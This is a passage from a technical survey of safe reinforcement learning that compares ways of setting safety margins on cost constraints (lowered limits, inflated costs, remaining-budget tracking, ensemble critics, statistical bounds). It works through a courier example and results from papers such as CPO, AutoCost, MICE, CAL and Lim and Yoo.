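Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning*, set the margin during learning, without a simulator. A cost critic D predicts how much an agent will exceed a constraint in total if it behaves as safely as possible after its next action. The agent chooses only among actions for which D is at most zero. Kandel and Moura train D on a stricter constraint, g + q ≤ 0, and calculate the offset q from the critic's temporal-difference errors:

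temporal-difference error = c + γ min D(s′, a′) − D(s, a)

The temporal-difference error compares the critic's prediction with a better-informed one that combines the cost of the latest step with the lowest prediction for the next state. Kandel and Moura collect these errors and consider every probability distribution within a certain distance of the observed one. They choose the smallest margin q that covers the error with the required probability under the worst of these distributions. The allowed distance shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the margin narrows as the data accumulate and the critic improves.

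They tested the method on a simulated lithium-ion battery, which the agent had to charge quickly from 20% to 70% without exceeding 3.6 volts. The allowed risk was 2%. The agent trained for 25 episodes in each of ten runs, with the offset applied from the second episode onwards. Three of the 240 episodes with the offset (1.25%) exceeded the voltage limit, which is too few to show that the true rate is below 2%. An ordinary Q-learning agent with a penalty for excess voltage did far worse, and was still overcharging the battery after 25 episodes.

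The method treats temporal-difference errors as errors in the predicted cost. Kandel and Moura acknowledge that the two aren't the same and call their guarantees idealised. For example, if the courier has never entered the square, has incurred no cost elsewhere, and has a critic that predicts zero cost everywhere, then every temporal-difference error is zero. q therefore shrinks even though the critic is badly wrong about the square. Measurement noise can instead keep q above zero after the critic has stopped improving.

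The method also uses a single offset per constraint for all states, so the margin is larger than necessary where the critic is accurate and possibly too small in states the agent rarely visits. It also assumes that the environment doesn't change, because data from before a change would describe constraints that no longer apply.

### The cost error depends on the policy

In robust predictive control, an engineer can calculate the margin in advance because the disturbance doesn't depend on the plan. But in reinforcement learning, the underestimate u(π) depends on the policy, so a stricter limit that changes the policy also changes the underestimate.

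Suppose the courier has a third option, a side street with a reward of 6.5. Its estimated cost is 20 but its true cost is 28, while the estimates for the slow and fast routes are correct at 10 and 40. At a limit of 25, the algorithm chooses the side street for three quarters of deliveries and the fast route for the rest. The true average cost is 31, which is 6 over the limit, so a margin of 6 looks sufficient. But with that margin, the courier stops using the fast route and takes the side street more often, which widens the gap between the true and estimated average cost.

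| Margin | Enforced limit | Share of side-street deliveries | True cost | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75% | 31 | 6 |
| 6 | 19 | 90% | 26.2 | 7.2 |
| 7.2 | 17.8 | 78% | 24.0 | 6.2 |
| 6.24 | 18.76 | 88% | 25.8 | 7.0 |
| 6.67 | 18.33 | 83% | 25 | 6.7 |

Setting each new margin equal to the last measured error makes the margin alternate between too small and too large. Here it slowly settles at 6.67. If the side street's true cost were more than 30, the swings would grow instead.

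Bisection avoids these swings. Since 6 is too small and 7.2 is large enough, the designer tries 6.6 next and keeps halving the interval. This works only if a larger margin reliably lowers the true cost. Two training runs with the same margin can produce different policies, and an unlucky run could make bisection discard the wrong half. Bayesian optimisation can account for this noise.

The networks that Pan and colleagues use have a related weakness. They learn to predict the worst value of g from batches run under earlier policies. Changing the back-offs changes the agent's actions and how the rest of the batch unfolds, so the predictions may be wrong for the new policy. Tuning can compensate because it measures how often simulated batches break a constraint. Any later change to the reward, the data or the network requires new measurements.

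A designer can also reduce the error that the back-offs must cover. Mowbray and colleagues do this by subtracting a second penalty from the reward when the policy enters states where the Gaussian process is uncertain, which steers training towards policies whose outcomes the model can predict.

### A limit on a total

Predictive control and the back-offs used for chemical processes can apply a different margin at each step. Lowering the budget d in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) tightens only the limit on expected total cost, so the agent can still choose when to incur cost and in which episodes.

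Errors in estimated cost also add up over an episode, because an agent can't undo a cost it has already incurred. If the agent underestimates every step's cost by the same amount and costs aren't discounted, the margin must grow with the length of the episode. In the tank, the pump keeps correcting errors in the level, so they stay bounded however long the tank runs.

Recursive feasibility, the guarantee that a controller always has an acceptable plan, has no direct counterpart in a standard CMDP. The limit d applies only to the average cost over episodes, measured from the start. The agent may therefore reach a state where even the safest behaviour costs more than d, as long as lower-cost episodes offset it. Its policy normally depends on the current state but not on the cost so far, so the agent doesn't become more careful during an unusually high-cost episode.

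### Letting the policy see its remaining budget

The closest equivalent to feedback is to give the policy its remaining budget δ as an extra input. After a step with cost c, the remaining budget is exactly (δ − c)/γ, where γ is the discount factor. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses a remaining budget to rule out actions. Let Q*(s,a) be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve starting from state s with action a. The agent may take a only if Q*(s,a) ≤ δ. This keeps the total cost within the limit if both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

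With random outcomes, exact tracking can fail even if every estimate is correct. Suppose the courier has a budget of 25 and can turn into an alley at no immediate cost. The safest way onwards costs 10 if the alley is clear and 40 if it is blocked, and each happens half the time. The lowest expected cost is therefore 25, so the rule allows the turn. If the alley is clear, the courier may spend all 25 on a faster way onwards. If it is blocked, the courier has to spend 40. Spending the full 25 whenever the alley is clear brings the average to 32.5, which is over budget. To average 25, the courier would have to spend only 10 in those cases.

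Brahmanage and Kumar replace exact tracking with a different update:

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s,a))/γ

In the alley, the new budget is 10 if the way is clear and 40 if it is blocked, so the average stays at 25.

To see why this works in general, let k = δ − V*(s) be the spare budget, and let A = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) be the extra expected cost of choosing a instead of the safest action. The update gives k′ = (k − A)/γ. Every allowed action has A ≤ k, so k never becomes negative and the agent always has an allowed action. This is the closest analogue of recursive feasibility. Because k never becomes negative, the discounted sum of the extra costs can't exceed the initial k. The policy's expected cost is V* at the start plus the expected value of that sum, so it is at most the initial δ.

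The rule can be stricter than the original limit. On a single delivery with a budget of 25, it forbids the fast route, which costs 40, so the courier always takes the slow route and earns 4. Choosing each route half the time would earn 7 on average. If an episode had two deliveries and a budget of 50, the courier could take each route once and still average 7 per delivery. In a small grid world, Brahmanage and Kumar's method earned slightly less than the optimum when movements were random and matched it when they were deterministic.

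Brahmanage and Kumar also tested the method on 38 tasks in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset. The method's average cost was 57% of the limit in 21 Safety Gym tasks, 67% in eight tasks from a similar suite and 81% in nine driving tasks. The Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 106%, 104% and 80%. It earned more reward than their method in the first two groups, but less in the driving tasks. In these tests, they trained the policy on examples of allowed actions and added no penalty for forbidden ones. Their theorem assumes that the policy never takes a forbidden action, so it doesn't strictly cover the trained networks.

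V* and Q* describe the safest possible behaviour, so they don't change when the reward-seeking policy does, but the agent still has to estimate both from data. The new update also loses some feedback because its formula doesn't include the observed cost. If the critic fails to predict a cost of 5, the new update doesn't lower the budget after the agent incurs it, as exact tracking would.

### A threshold for each step

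In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) keeps that feedback by using the cost incurred so far. With a budget B, a cost so far of C_t and an episode of T steps, the threshold for the next action is

τ_t = (B − C_t)/(T − t)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A safety filter, or shield, lets the policy's action through if its estimated cost is at most τ_t, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. In dense or rapidly changing traffic, the shield multiplies the threshold by a factor below 1.

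With a budget B of 25 for 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025. If the agent has spent 20 by the halfway point, the threshold falls to 0.01. If it has spent nothing, the threshold rises to 0.05. No step may use more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total stays within B in every episode, not only on average. This guarantee requires accurate cost estimates and, in every state, a fallback action that keeps the cost within the threshold. Tomashevskiy assumes that such an action exists, whereas designers of robust predictive controllers have to prove the corresponding property.

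Equal shares work well when costs arrive in small amounts. In Safety Gym, where each unsafe step typically costs 1, this shield would block all contact with hazards until the last 25 steps, even if the agent had spent none of its budget. Tomashevskiy instead uses a cost based on the distance to other vehicles.

If the agent can observe its true costs, the feedback reduces the effect of an underestimate but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose every action costs 0.02 more than estimated and the agent always uses its full allowance. With a fixed threshold of 0.025, it would spend 45 and exceed the budget by 20. With the updated threshold, it uses up the budget after about 714 steps. If it then takes only actions with an estimated cost of zero, each remaining step still costs 0.02, and it finishes about 5.7 over budget.

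Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in traffic conditions. The shield lowered the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same learned policy without a shield, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tracking the budget from the effect of simply blocking risky actions.

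## Does lowering the limit or inflating the cost work in deep reinforcement learning?

Most deep reinforcement learning programs take the cost limit and the cost function as inputs, so a designer can add a safety margin without changing the algorithm, either by lowering the limit or by adding to the cost. These two changes are often equivalent.

### When a higher cost is just a lower limit

Suppose the designer adds a constant Δ to the cost of every step. In an endless discounted task, every policy's total cost then rises by the same amount:

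Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ)

Keeping the new total within d is therefore the same as keeping the original total within d − Δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, adding 0.05 to the cost of each step has the same effect as lowering the limit by 5. Likewise, doubling every cost has the same effect as halving the limit.

The equivalence does not hold when episodes vary in length, because longer episodes collect more of the added cost. Suppose one policy takes 100 steps and costs 20, while another ends after 50 steps and costs 22. Adding 0.1 per step raises their totals to 30 and 27. Under a limit of 28, only the second policy is allowed, although its true cost is higher. In the Ant-Gather task that Achiam and colleagues used, the episode ends when the ant falls over, and the agent loses 10 reward. A large enough constant could make falling over the easiest way to stay within the limit. A per-step constant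 makes sense if the designer expects to underestimate each step's cost by a similar amount, because the total error then also grows with episode length.

Inflating the cost by an amount that depends on the state or action can change which behaviour appears to have a low cost, which lowering the limit can't do. In the earlier courier example, the side street's cost is estimated at 20 but is really 28.

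| Change | Policy chosen | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% side street, 25% fast | 31 | 7.4 |
| Limit lowered by 6.67 | 83% side street, 17% slow | 25 | 6.1 |
| 8 added to the side street | 50% fast, 50% slow | 25 | 7 |
| 8 added to the fast route | 82% side street, 18% fast | 30.1 | 7.1 |

Adding 8 to the side street's estimated cost corrects the error where it occurs, so the courier meets the limit and earns more than it would with a lower limit. But the designer has to know which estimate is wrong, because adding the same 8 to the fast route's cost barely reduces the violation.

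Some additions to the cost vary from state to state but are still equivalent to changing the limit. Suppose each state s has a number f(s), and γf(s′) − f(s) is added to the cost of moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of these terms, everything cancels except −f at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Achiam and colleagues derive this from the identity that underlies their bound on constraint violations.

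### What CPO's guarantee covers

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) estimates a new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues prove that after one update, the true cost satisfies

J_C(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones, measured by an average called the KL divergence. ε is the most that expected cost can change, up or down, from any state if the agent follows the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards.

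The estimate would be exact if both policies visited each state equally often. The proof therefore bounds how much these frequencies can change. A limit of δ on the KL divergence means the action probabilities differ by at most √(δ/2) on average. Small differences in action can lead the agent to different states, where it acts differently again, and this compounding contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). Adding up the cost error over the discounted future contributes the other.

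With the settings used in the CPO experiments, a γ of 0.995 and a δ of 0.01, the bound allows a violation of about 5,600ε. This is looser than necessary, because the proof allows the two sets of visit frequencies to differ by a total of 28, when two probability distributions can't differ by more than 2. Using 2 instead gives a bound of 400ε. With an ε of 0.1, that still allows a violation of 40, and the limits in these experiments were 10 or less. The bound therefore doesn't explain why CPO's violations were small in the experiments.

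The bound shows that violations needn't build up from one update to the next, because each update starts from a new measurement of the current policy's cost. However, it assumes that this measurement and the cost critic are correct and that CPO solves each update exactly, so the bound covers only the error from using the old policy's states.

Achiam and colleagues also describe an update with a built-in margin that grows with the change in the policy. In theory, this update never breaks the limit. They didn't use it because, when γ is close to 1, the margin is so large that the policy could take only very small steps. They fixed the maximum step size instead and added a separate safety factor to the cost.

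### Adding cost before the agent reaches danger

This safety factor is called cost shaping. A small neural network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next T steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost of the current step. The network learns from new data at every iteration. An agent heading for an unsafe area therefore incurs cost before it arrives, which also gives the algorithm a smoother signal to learn from.

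The time horizon T was 5 steps for the point mass in Circle and 20 steps for the ant and the humanoid. If an ant is certain to enter an unsafe state in 20 steps, the predictions can add as much as 20 units of cost before then, which is twice the limit of 10 in Ant-Circle. In Ant-Gather the limit was only 0.2, so Achiam and colleagues multiplied the added cost by 0.01, which kept it to at most 0.2 on the way to a bomb. The size of this margin therefore depends on the weight and the time horizon, which the designer has to choose with the limit in mind.

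One experiment compared the true costs of CPO agents trained with and without cost shaping. Shaping generally kept the agents closer to the limit and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, but those errors were already small. The experiment didn't include agents with a lower limit and no shaping, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came from adding cost near danger or simply from having a margin.

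The prediction network can also fail where the agent most needs a margin. If the agent has never entered a certain unsafe area, the network may predict almost no risk there and add almost no cost.

A high estimate can also lead to unsafe behavior. Achiam and colleagues found that one way of calculating the cost critic's signal greatly overestimated how strongly changes to the policy would affect cost, which led to unsafe updates. A likely reason is that when an agent was over its limit, a small correction seemed to be enough. For the more complex robots, they fixed this by giving less weight to costs further in the future when estimating the effect of an action.

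### Limits that no policy can meet

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tried to eliminate violations in Safety Gym. They tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The latter combines dual ascent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each policy update small. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to 0.5. With a limit of zero, both methods still had some violations at the end of training. They then tried negative limits and several new cost functions.

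| Change | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0 | Some violations | Some violations |
| Limit of −0.1 | Almost no violations, much less reward | Little change |
| Limit of −1.0 | No violations, much less reward | Little change |
| Cost equal to the distance moved towards the nearest hazard | No violations, much less reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| Cost of 1 for any step that brings the robot no farther from the nearest hazard | No violations, very low reward | Almost no violations, very low reward |

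Costs in these tasks are never negative, so no policy can meet a negative limit. The results depend on what each algorithm does when its constraint is impossible to satisfy.

He et al. explain that a negative limit makes CPO consider only the constraint when it updates the policy. This fits CPO's recovery step, which ignores reward. Let c be the current excess over the limit, let s measure how strongly small policy changes can affect the cost, and let δ be CPO's cap on the size of each policy update. In CPO's approximate update, a permitted change can bring the cost down to the limit only if c² ≤ 2δs. For a policy with zero true cost, c is 0.1 under the limit of −0.1 and 1 under the limit of −1.0, so reaching the limit of −1.0 requires an s 100 times as large. CPO is therefore more likely to ignore reward under the limit of −1.0, which may be why only that limit eliminated violations completely.

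For Lagrangian methods, their explanation is that a negative limit applies roughly the same penalty at each update as a limit of zero. Dual ascent supports this only in part. It changes the multiplier by the step size η times the excess cost. With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never negative. A limit of −1.0 adds a further η at every update. Suppose that η is 0.01, training lasts 300 updates and the cost averages 1. The multiplier then rises by 3 with a limit of zero, by 3.3 with a limit of −0.1 and by 6 with a limit of −1.0, so the penalty at −1.0 is clearly different. If the cost averages 10, the rises are 30, 30.3 and 33, which fit their explanation well.

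Optimisers such as Adam can also hide the difference, because they rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients. If a program updates the multiplier this way, an excess of 1 and an excess of 2 can raise it at almost the same rate. In either case, the multiplier should keep rising as long as training continues, so a longer run might have produced a much more cautious policy.

He et al. conclude that tuning the limit can't help Lagrangian methods reach zero violations. That conclusion doesn't extend to limits a policy can meet. If an agent's limit drops from 25 to 20 and dual ascent converges, its measured cost should drop to 20. He et al.'s own agents followed a limit of 0.5.

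### Searching for a better cost function

The first distance-based cost in the table increases when the robot moves towards a hazard but subtracts nothing when it moves away. He and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts cost when the robot moves away, and neither algorithm reached zero violations with it. They blame the negative costs, which make a limit of zero meaningless in most situations. Without discounting, the costs over an episode add up to the starting distance from the nearest hazard minus the final distance, so a robot can drive through a hazard and out again without changing its total.

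No hand-designed cost worked well for both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so AutoCost automates the search. It adds the output of a neural network with 41 parameters to the original cost. The network receives the robot's readings of nearby hazards or obstacles, and its output is never negative. The search starts with 50 random networks and uses each one to train an agent with each algorithm. It keeps the 10% of networks with the fewest violations, changes them randomly to produce the next 50, and repeats. Once more than 10% of the networks reach zero violations, it keeps those with the highest reward. The search took 54 hours, compared with about four hours to train agents on a single task.

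The winning network adds cost in the area around each hazard, giving the robot a spatial safety margin. In tests with five random seeds, this cost and a limit of zero eliminated violations for both algorithms in the original task and in three others with different goals or obstacles, but reward was lower than without the added cost. The same network worked for a wheeled robot, but CPO failed to learn the task with the four-legged Doggo.

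Neither algorithm brought the combined cost down to zero, even though the true cost reached zero. The agents were still exceeding the enforced limit, so the added cost kept pushing them away from hazards. A negative limit in CPO has a similar effect, except that here the pressure depends on the robot's position.

He and colleagues also set margins around the hazards by hand. Their "3x" margin also eliminated violations, but it earned much less reward than the network's margin. This comparison favours the network, because the search had tried many candidates and kept the one that earned the most reward without violations. The network's success in tasks outside the search is better evidence. The hand-set margins also required the exact size and distance of each hazard, while the network used only sensor readings.

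### Adding cost near remembered violations

Gao and colleagues compared each cost critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy, and found that the predictions were consistently too low. To correct this, their method, MICE, stores the states where the agent recently incurred a cost and adds cost to states that resemble them.

MICE first compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers. It then finds the ten stored states closest to the current one and gives each a similarity score of

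0.001/(distance² + 0.001)

MICE sums these scores, takes the square root, and rescales the result to get the added cost. Before rescaling, the added cost is about 3.2 for a state that exactly matches ten stored ones, about 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from all ten, and about 0.1 for a state at a distance of 1.

A weight β controls how much of this cost the critic receives. MICE raises β when the critic predicts lower costs than those measured in recent episodes, and lowers β when it predicts higher ones. β also shrinks as training continues, so the margin fades even if the agent still needs it.

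The bound on violations after one update is the same as CPO's, except that d becomes d − I, where I is the expected total added cost under the new policy. This lowers the worst-case bound on the expected cost, but it doesn't guarantee a lower probability of exceeding the limit, as Gao and colleagues say it does. CPO with a limit of d − I would have the same bound, so the proof doesn't show that it matters where the added cost falls.

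The researchers tested MICE on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot must keep below a speed limit. They trained each method six times per task, for 10 million steps each time, with a cost limit of 25. MICE had fewer violations than the other methods, with similar or higher reward, and stayed within the cost limit throughout training in the speed tasks. Its critic's average error also moved close to zero. Using the higher of two critics' predictions instead reduced the underestimate but didn't remove it.

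To test whether any added cost would work, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. All three reduced performance, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. They conclude that a larger added cost doesn't necessarily make the agent safer.

The meaning of this result depends on where the constants entered the calculation. The paper describes the change in two different ways, as replacing the added cost with constants and as adding constants to the cost critic.

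If the constant is added to every step's cost, it lowers the limit by 100 times its value, because γ is 0.99. With β at 1, a constant of 3 turns the limit of 25 into −275. No policy can meet that limit, or the lower limits that constants of 5 and 15 produce, so the test would be closer to AutoCost's negative limits than to an ordinary margin. In the CPO version of MICE, the constant might have no effect, because that version calculates the remaining budget from the true cost and uses the added cost only to work out which policy changes would raise or lower the total cost. Adding the same constant to every action's cost doesn't change that second calculation.

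Adding a constant k to the critic's predictions can even loosen the constraint. The algorithm evaluates each step by its temporal-difference error, which includes γ times the next prediction minus the current one. The constant changes each error by γk − k, and these changes sum to −k over the discounted future. In the version of MICE that uses PID control, this sum is part of the excess that drives the multiplier. A constant of 5 would then loosen the limit more than a constant of 3, which would match the reported order.

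The constants also weren't matched to the average size of the memory-based cost. Testing whether location matters would require comparing MICE with an agent whose limit is lower by the same average amount.

### Setting a back-off by testing

A designer who doesn't know where the cost estimate is wrong can still choose a fixed back-off with a train-and-test loop like the one for chemical processes, using the average cost instead of the success rate. If the trained policy's average cost in fresh episodes exceeds the limit, the designer lowers the enforced limit by the excess, retrains, and tests again in new episodes.

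When the courier's fast route costs 48 instead of the estimated 40, the first policy has a true cost of 29, so the designer lowers the enforced limit from 25 to 21. The courier then takes the fast route on 37% of deliveries instead of half. Its true cost falls from 29 to 23.9, and its reward falls from 7 to 6.2.

The test needs its own margin. With a standard deviation of 20 per delivery, the average of 400 deliveries has a standard error of 1. To be 95% confident that the true average is within 25, the designer should accept the policy only if the measured average is below about 23.4. The new policy, with a true average cost of 23.9, would usually fail this test even though it is within the limit. With more test deliveries, the designer could accept it without lowering the limit again.

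Even when every measurement is accurate, the excess measured on one policy is only a first guess at the margin the next one needs, as in the side-street example. Training runs also vary, so the designer should deploy the exact policy that passed the test, and test again after any retraining, even with the same settings.

Test episodes can easily miss rare events. A collision that costs 5,000 and happens once in 1,000 deliveries adds 5 to the average cost, but there is a 67% chance that 400 test deliveries will include no such collision, and the tests would then underestimate the average cost by 5. Simulated episodes also miss any costs that the simulator leaves out. Real episodes can reveal those costs, but running them may cause harm.

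The back-off can also be too large. The courier's safest route costs 10, so no policy can meet an enforced limit below 10. Lowering the limit further only pushes the agent harder to reduce cost, and the results depend on the algorithm, as they did in AutoCost. If the safest policy's true cost is above the original limit, no back-off will help, and the designer needs a safer route or a different robot.

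## Can the margin be computed from the uncertainty of the cost estimate?

A designer who sets the margin by trial and error has to retrain the agent after every adjustment. Some algorithms instead compute the margin during training from the uncertainty of their own cost estimate, so it is large when data are scarce and shrinks as more data accumulate.

Costs are uncertain in two ways. The courier's next delivery may cost more than usual because the square is crowded. The estimated average may also be wrong, because the courier has made only a few deliveries. For agents that must keep the actual cost of every decision under a threshold, *Safety by Design* (2026) gives each kind of uncertainty its own confidence level. When the limit applies to expected cost instead, the margin only has to cover the error in the estimated average.

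### Disagreement between cost critics

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure uncertainty by training several cost critics, known together as an ensemble. The critics share one design and one dataset but start from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, their predictions should agree. Elsewhere, the predictions depend more on the starting weights and spread out. The algorithm replaces the usual cost estimate with

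upper estimate = mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation

Suppose five critics predict that a policy will cost 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29. The mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the upper estimate is 26.4 when k is 0.5 and 30.7 when k is 2. With a limit of 25, the agent has to lower its cost in both cases, even though the average prediction is exactly at the limit. The margin also differs from action to action. If two actions have the same average prediction, the agent prefers the one the critics agree on more closely.

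Wu and colleagues designed this for off-policy learning, where the critic learns from data that older policies collected and so makes larger errors. The policy update searches for actions with low predicted cost, so it tends to pick actions whose cost the critic underestimates (the optimizer's curse). These underestimates then spread to the states that lead to them, because the critic learns to predict the cost of the current step plus its own prediction for the next state.

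To measure the bias, Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, which combines dual ascent with soft actor-critic, a popular off-policy algorithm. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes at several points during training and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. In both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within the limit. With an ensemble and a k of 2, the upper estimate was an approximate upper bound on the measured cost.

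The full method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), also adds a multiple of the current excess cost to the Lagrange multiplier, much like the proportional term in PID control. This damps the oscillations, so the agent collects more data around one policy and the critics' estimates for it move closer together. Over six random seeds on Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks, CAL matched the reward and constraint satisfaction of leading on-policy methods with far fewer samples. Setting k to zero caused many more violations, and in two of the tasks the agent never learned to meet its limit. Raising k generally lowered the cost, but setting it too high also reduced the reward.

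Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where it bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and could change its policy only once a week. In the last two weeks of the four-week trial, it missed the advertisers' target return on investment in 18% and 17% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. It also brought in more than twice as much in payments as any of them.

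### Critics can agree on a wrong answer

The number k doesn't correspond to a confidence level, because the standard deviation reflects only the errors that differ between critics. It misses the error they share because they learn from the same data. Suppose the true cost is 29 and five critics predict 21, 21.5, 22, 22.5 and 23. Their mean is 7 too low, but their standard deviation is only 0.7, so k would have to be about 10 to cover the error. Training more critics on the same data wouldn't remove the shared error.

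Sparse costs make this problem worse. In a Safety Gym task called PointButton2, CAL's upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that few steps incur any cost, which makes the cost hard to learn.

Another option is to use the highest prediction in the ensemble. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) makes an action less likely if its highest predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. With five independent, normally distributed errors, the highest prediction is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule is similar to using a k of about 1.2. Kwon and colleagues prove a lower bound on the spare budget at the next step, but the bound subtracts terms for the critic's error and for errors in predicting the next state. They therefore treat the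 comparison with the budget as a risk signal, not as proof that an action is safe.

COX-Q, the method from Li and colleagues, uses critics that predict a range of possible costs, and it computes its margin from that range. For the speed-limit tasks, it pools all the critics' quantiles, discards the lowest ones and averages the rest. Suppose one critic predicts 0, 2, 5, 10 and 30, and another predicts 0, 4, 8, 15 and 45. The average of all ten numbers is 11.9, and dropping the two zeros raises it to 14.9.

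This margin comes mainly from the variation between episodes, so it exists even when the critics' estimates match. It can be absent when the agent needs it. If a route always costs the same amount and both critics predict the same wrong figure for it, all the quantiles are equal, and discarding some of them doesn't change the estimate.

In the navigation tasks, COX-Q keeps every quantile and allows for both kinds of uncertainty. For each quantile, it takes the mean across critics plus a multiple of their standard deviation, then averages the results for the highest-cost outcomes. The critics' predictions also limit how far the agent can change its action to explore. If the predicted cost is 7, the cost limit is 10, and changing the action raises the cost by 6 per unit, the agent may change its action by at most half a unit. This control works only if the cost predictions are accurate.

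By the end of training, COX-Q's average prediction error in the navigation tasks was close to zero, while the competing methods were either too cautious or unstable. But COX-Q underestimated costs early in training, which led Li and colleagues to conclude that, when costs are sparse, biased cost predictions hinder safety more than the way the agent explores. They name the uncertainty estimate as the method's main limitation. Because all the critics learn from the same pool of quantiles, they receive similar updates, and their estimates may be too similar in states that the data barely cover.

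### A margin from the number of samples

Some statistical bounds don't depend on disagreement between critics. Lim and Yoo (2026) use one in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* to train agents in thousands of simulated environments at once. Each environment runs for only ten steps between policy updates, but an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If all the environments start together, no new episode has finished at most updates, so the algorithm has to reuse an old measurement of the total cost. In the Point/Goal task, which had a cost limit of 25, agents trained this way ended with an average cost of 55.

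Lim and Yoo therefore divide the environments into 100 groups that start at different points in the episode, ten steps apart. Every batch of data then covers the whole episode. Multiplying an environment's cost over its ten steps by 100 gives one rough estimate of the cost of an episode, and the algorithm averages these estimates over all the environments. It then enforces

estimate + β + ε ≤ d

The term β covers sampling error. The term ε covers a mismatch in the data, since a robot that is halfway through an episode got there partly under earlier policies. Lim and Yoo calculate β from the empirical Bernstein inequality:

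β = S √(2 ln(2/δ)/E) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(E − 1))

Here E is the number of environments, S is the standard deviation of their estimates, R is the largest value an estimate can take, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. As E grows, the first part shrinks in proportion to 1/√E. The second shrinks faster and allows for high costs missing from the batch.

In Point/Goal, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard, so an environment that is unsafe for all ten steps gives an estimate of 1,000, which is the value of R. A plausible value for S is 100, because at an average cost of 25, S would be about 49 if unsafe steps occurred independently and about 156 if each environment were unsafe for either all ten steps or none. With δ at 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69. For 2,000 environments, the two parts of β are then 6.1 and 4.3, which add up to 10.4.

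The table compares these calculated values with Lim and Yoo's measurements for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), averaged over eight seeds. The margin in their experiments includes both β and ε.

| Environments | Calculated β | Cost without margin | Cost with margin | Reward without margin | Reward with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| 4,000 | 6.4 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 13.4 |
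| 8,000 | 4.1 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 18.8 |
| 16,000 | 2.7 | 25.7 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 32,000 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 23.4 |

Without a margin, the agents ended slightly over the limit of 25. With a margin, they ended below the limit by 11.1, 5.0, 3.8, 2.3 and 1.9, which is close to the calculated β in every row. The match is partly luck, because the calculation uses an assumed S. Even without a margin, reward rises down the table because more environments provide more training data, so the effect of the margin is the difference within each row.

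Nearly all of the improvement came from β. With ε alone, the cost changed by at most 1.3 and stayed above the limit at every scale. The algorithm calculates ε by learning how much more or less often the current policy would reach each starting state than the batch suggests. The guarantee assumes that ε is at least as large as the true mismatch, but a learned correction may be too small.

Running many short segments makes the bound usable. The 20,000 steps in the smallest batch would cover only 20 complete episodes, and with E = 20 the second part of β alone would be about 453.

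The guarantee applies to the policy that collected the batch, but the update replaces that policy. It also holds separately for each update, so with a 5% chance of failure each time, up to 25 of the 500 bounds in a training run could be expected to fail. For 95% confidence that none of them fails, δ would have to be 0.0001. With S still at 100, β would then be 7.9 for 8,000 environments and 21.5 for 2,000, which would leave only 3.5 of the budget.

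### More samples don't correct a critic

Lim and Yoo also tried averaging a cost critic's predictions over the states in the batch, instead of adding up observed costs. The table shows this version's final cost with the margin in Point/Goal and in Car/Goal, the same task with a robot that steers like a car. The Car/Goal results stop at 8,000 environments.

| Environments | Point/Goal | Car/Goal |
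|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 22.2 |
| 4,000 | 24.6 | 25.8 |
| 8,000 | 26.9 | 26.4 |
| 16,000 | 23.9 | – |
| 32,000 | 24.9 | – |

The version that used observed costs stayed below the limit of 25 in all eight cases, while the version that used the critic's predictions exceeded it in three. In the critic's version, β covers only the error from averaging over a limited number of states. If the critic's predictions are 10% too low everywhere, their average is 10% too low no matter how many states are in the batch. Adding environments makes β smaller without correcting the critic, so the margin may no longer cover the critic's error. But the violations didn't grow steadily with scale. In Point/Goal, the cost was back under the limit at 16,000 and 32,000 environments.

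The critic also learns partly from its own predictions, because its training target is the cost of a few observed steps plus its own estimate of all later costs. With such short runs, that estimate makes up much of the target. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that their margin doesn't allow for errors in the critic, and expect that allowing for them would make the agent more cautious.

### Testing on data that didn't choose the policy

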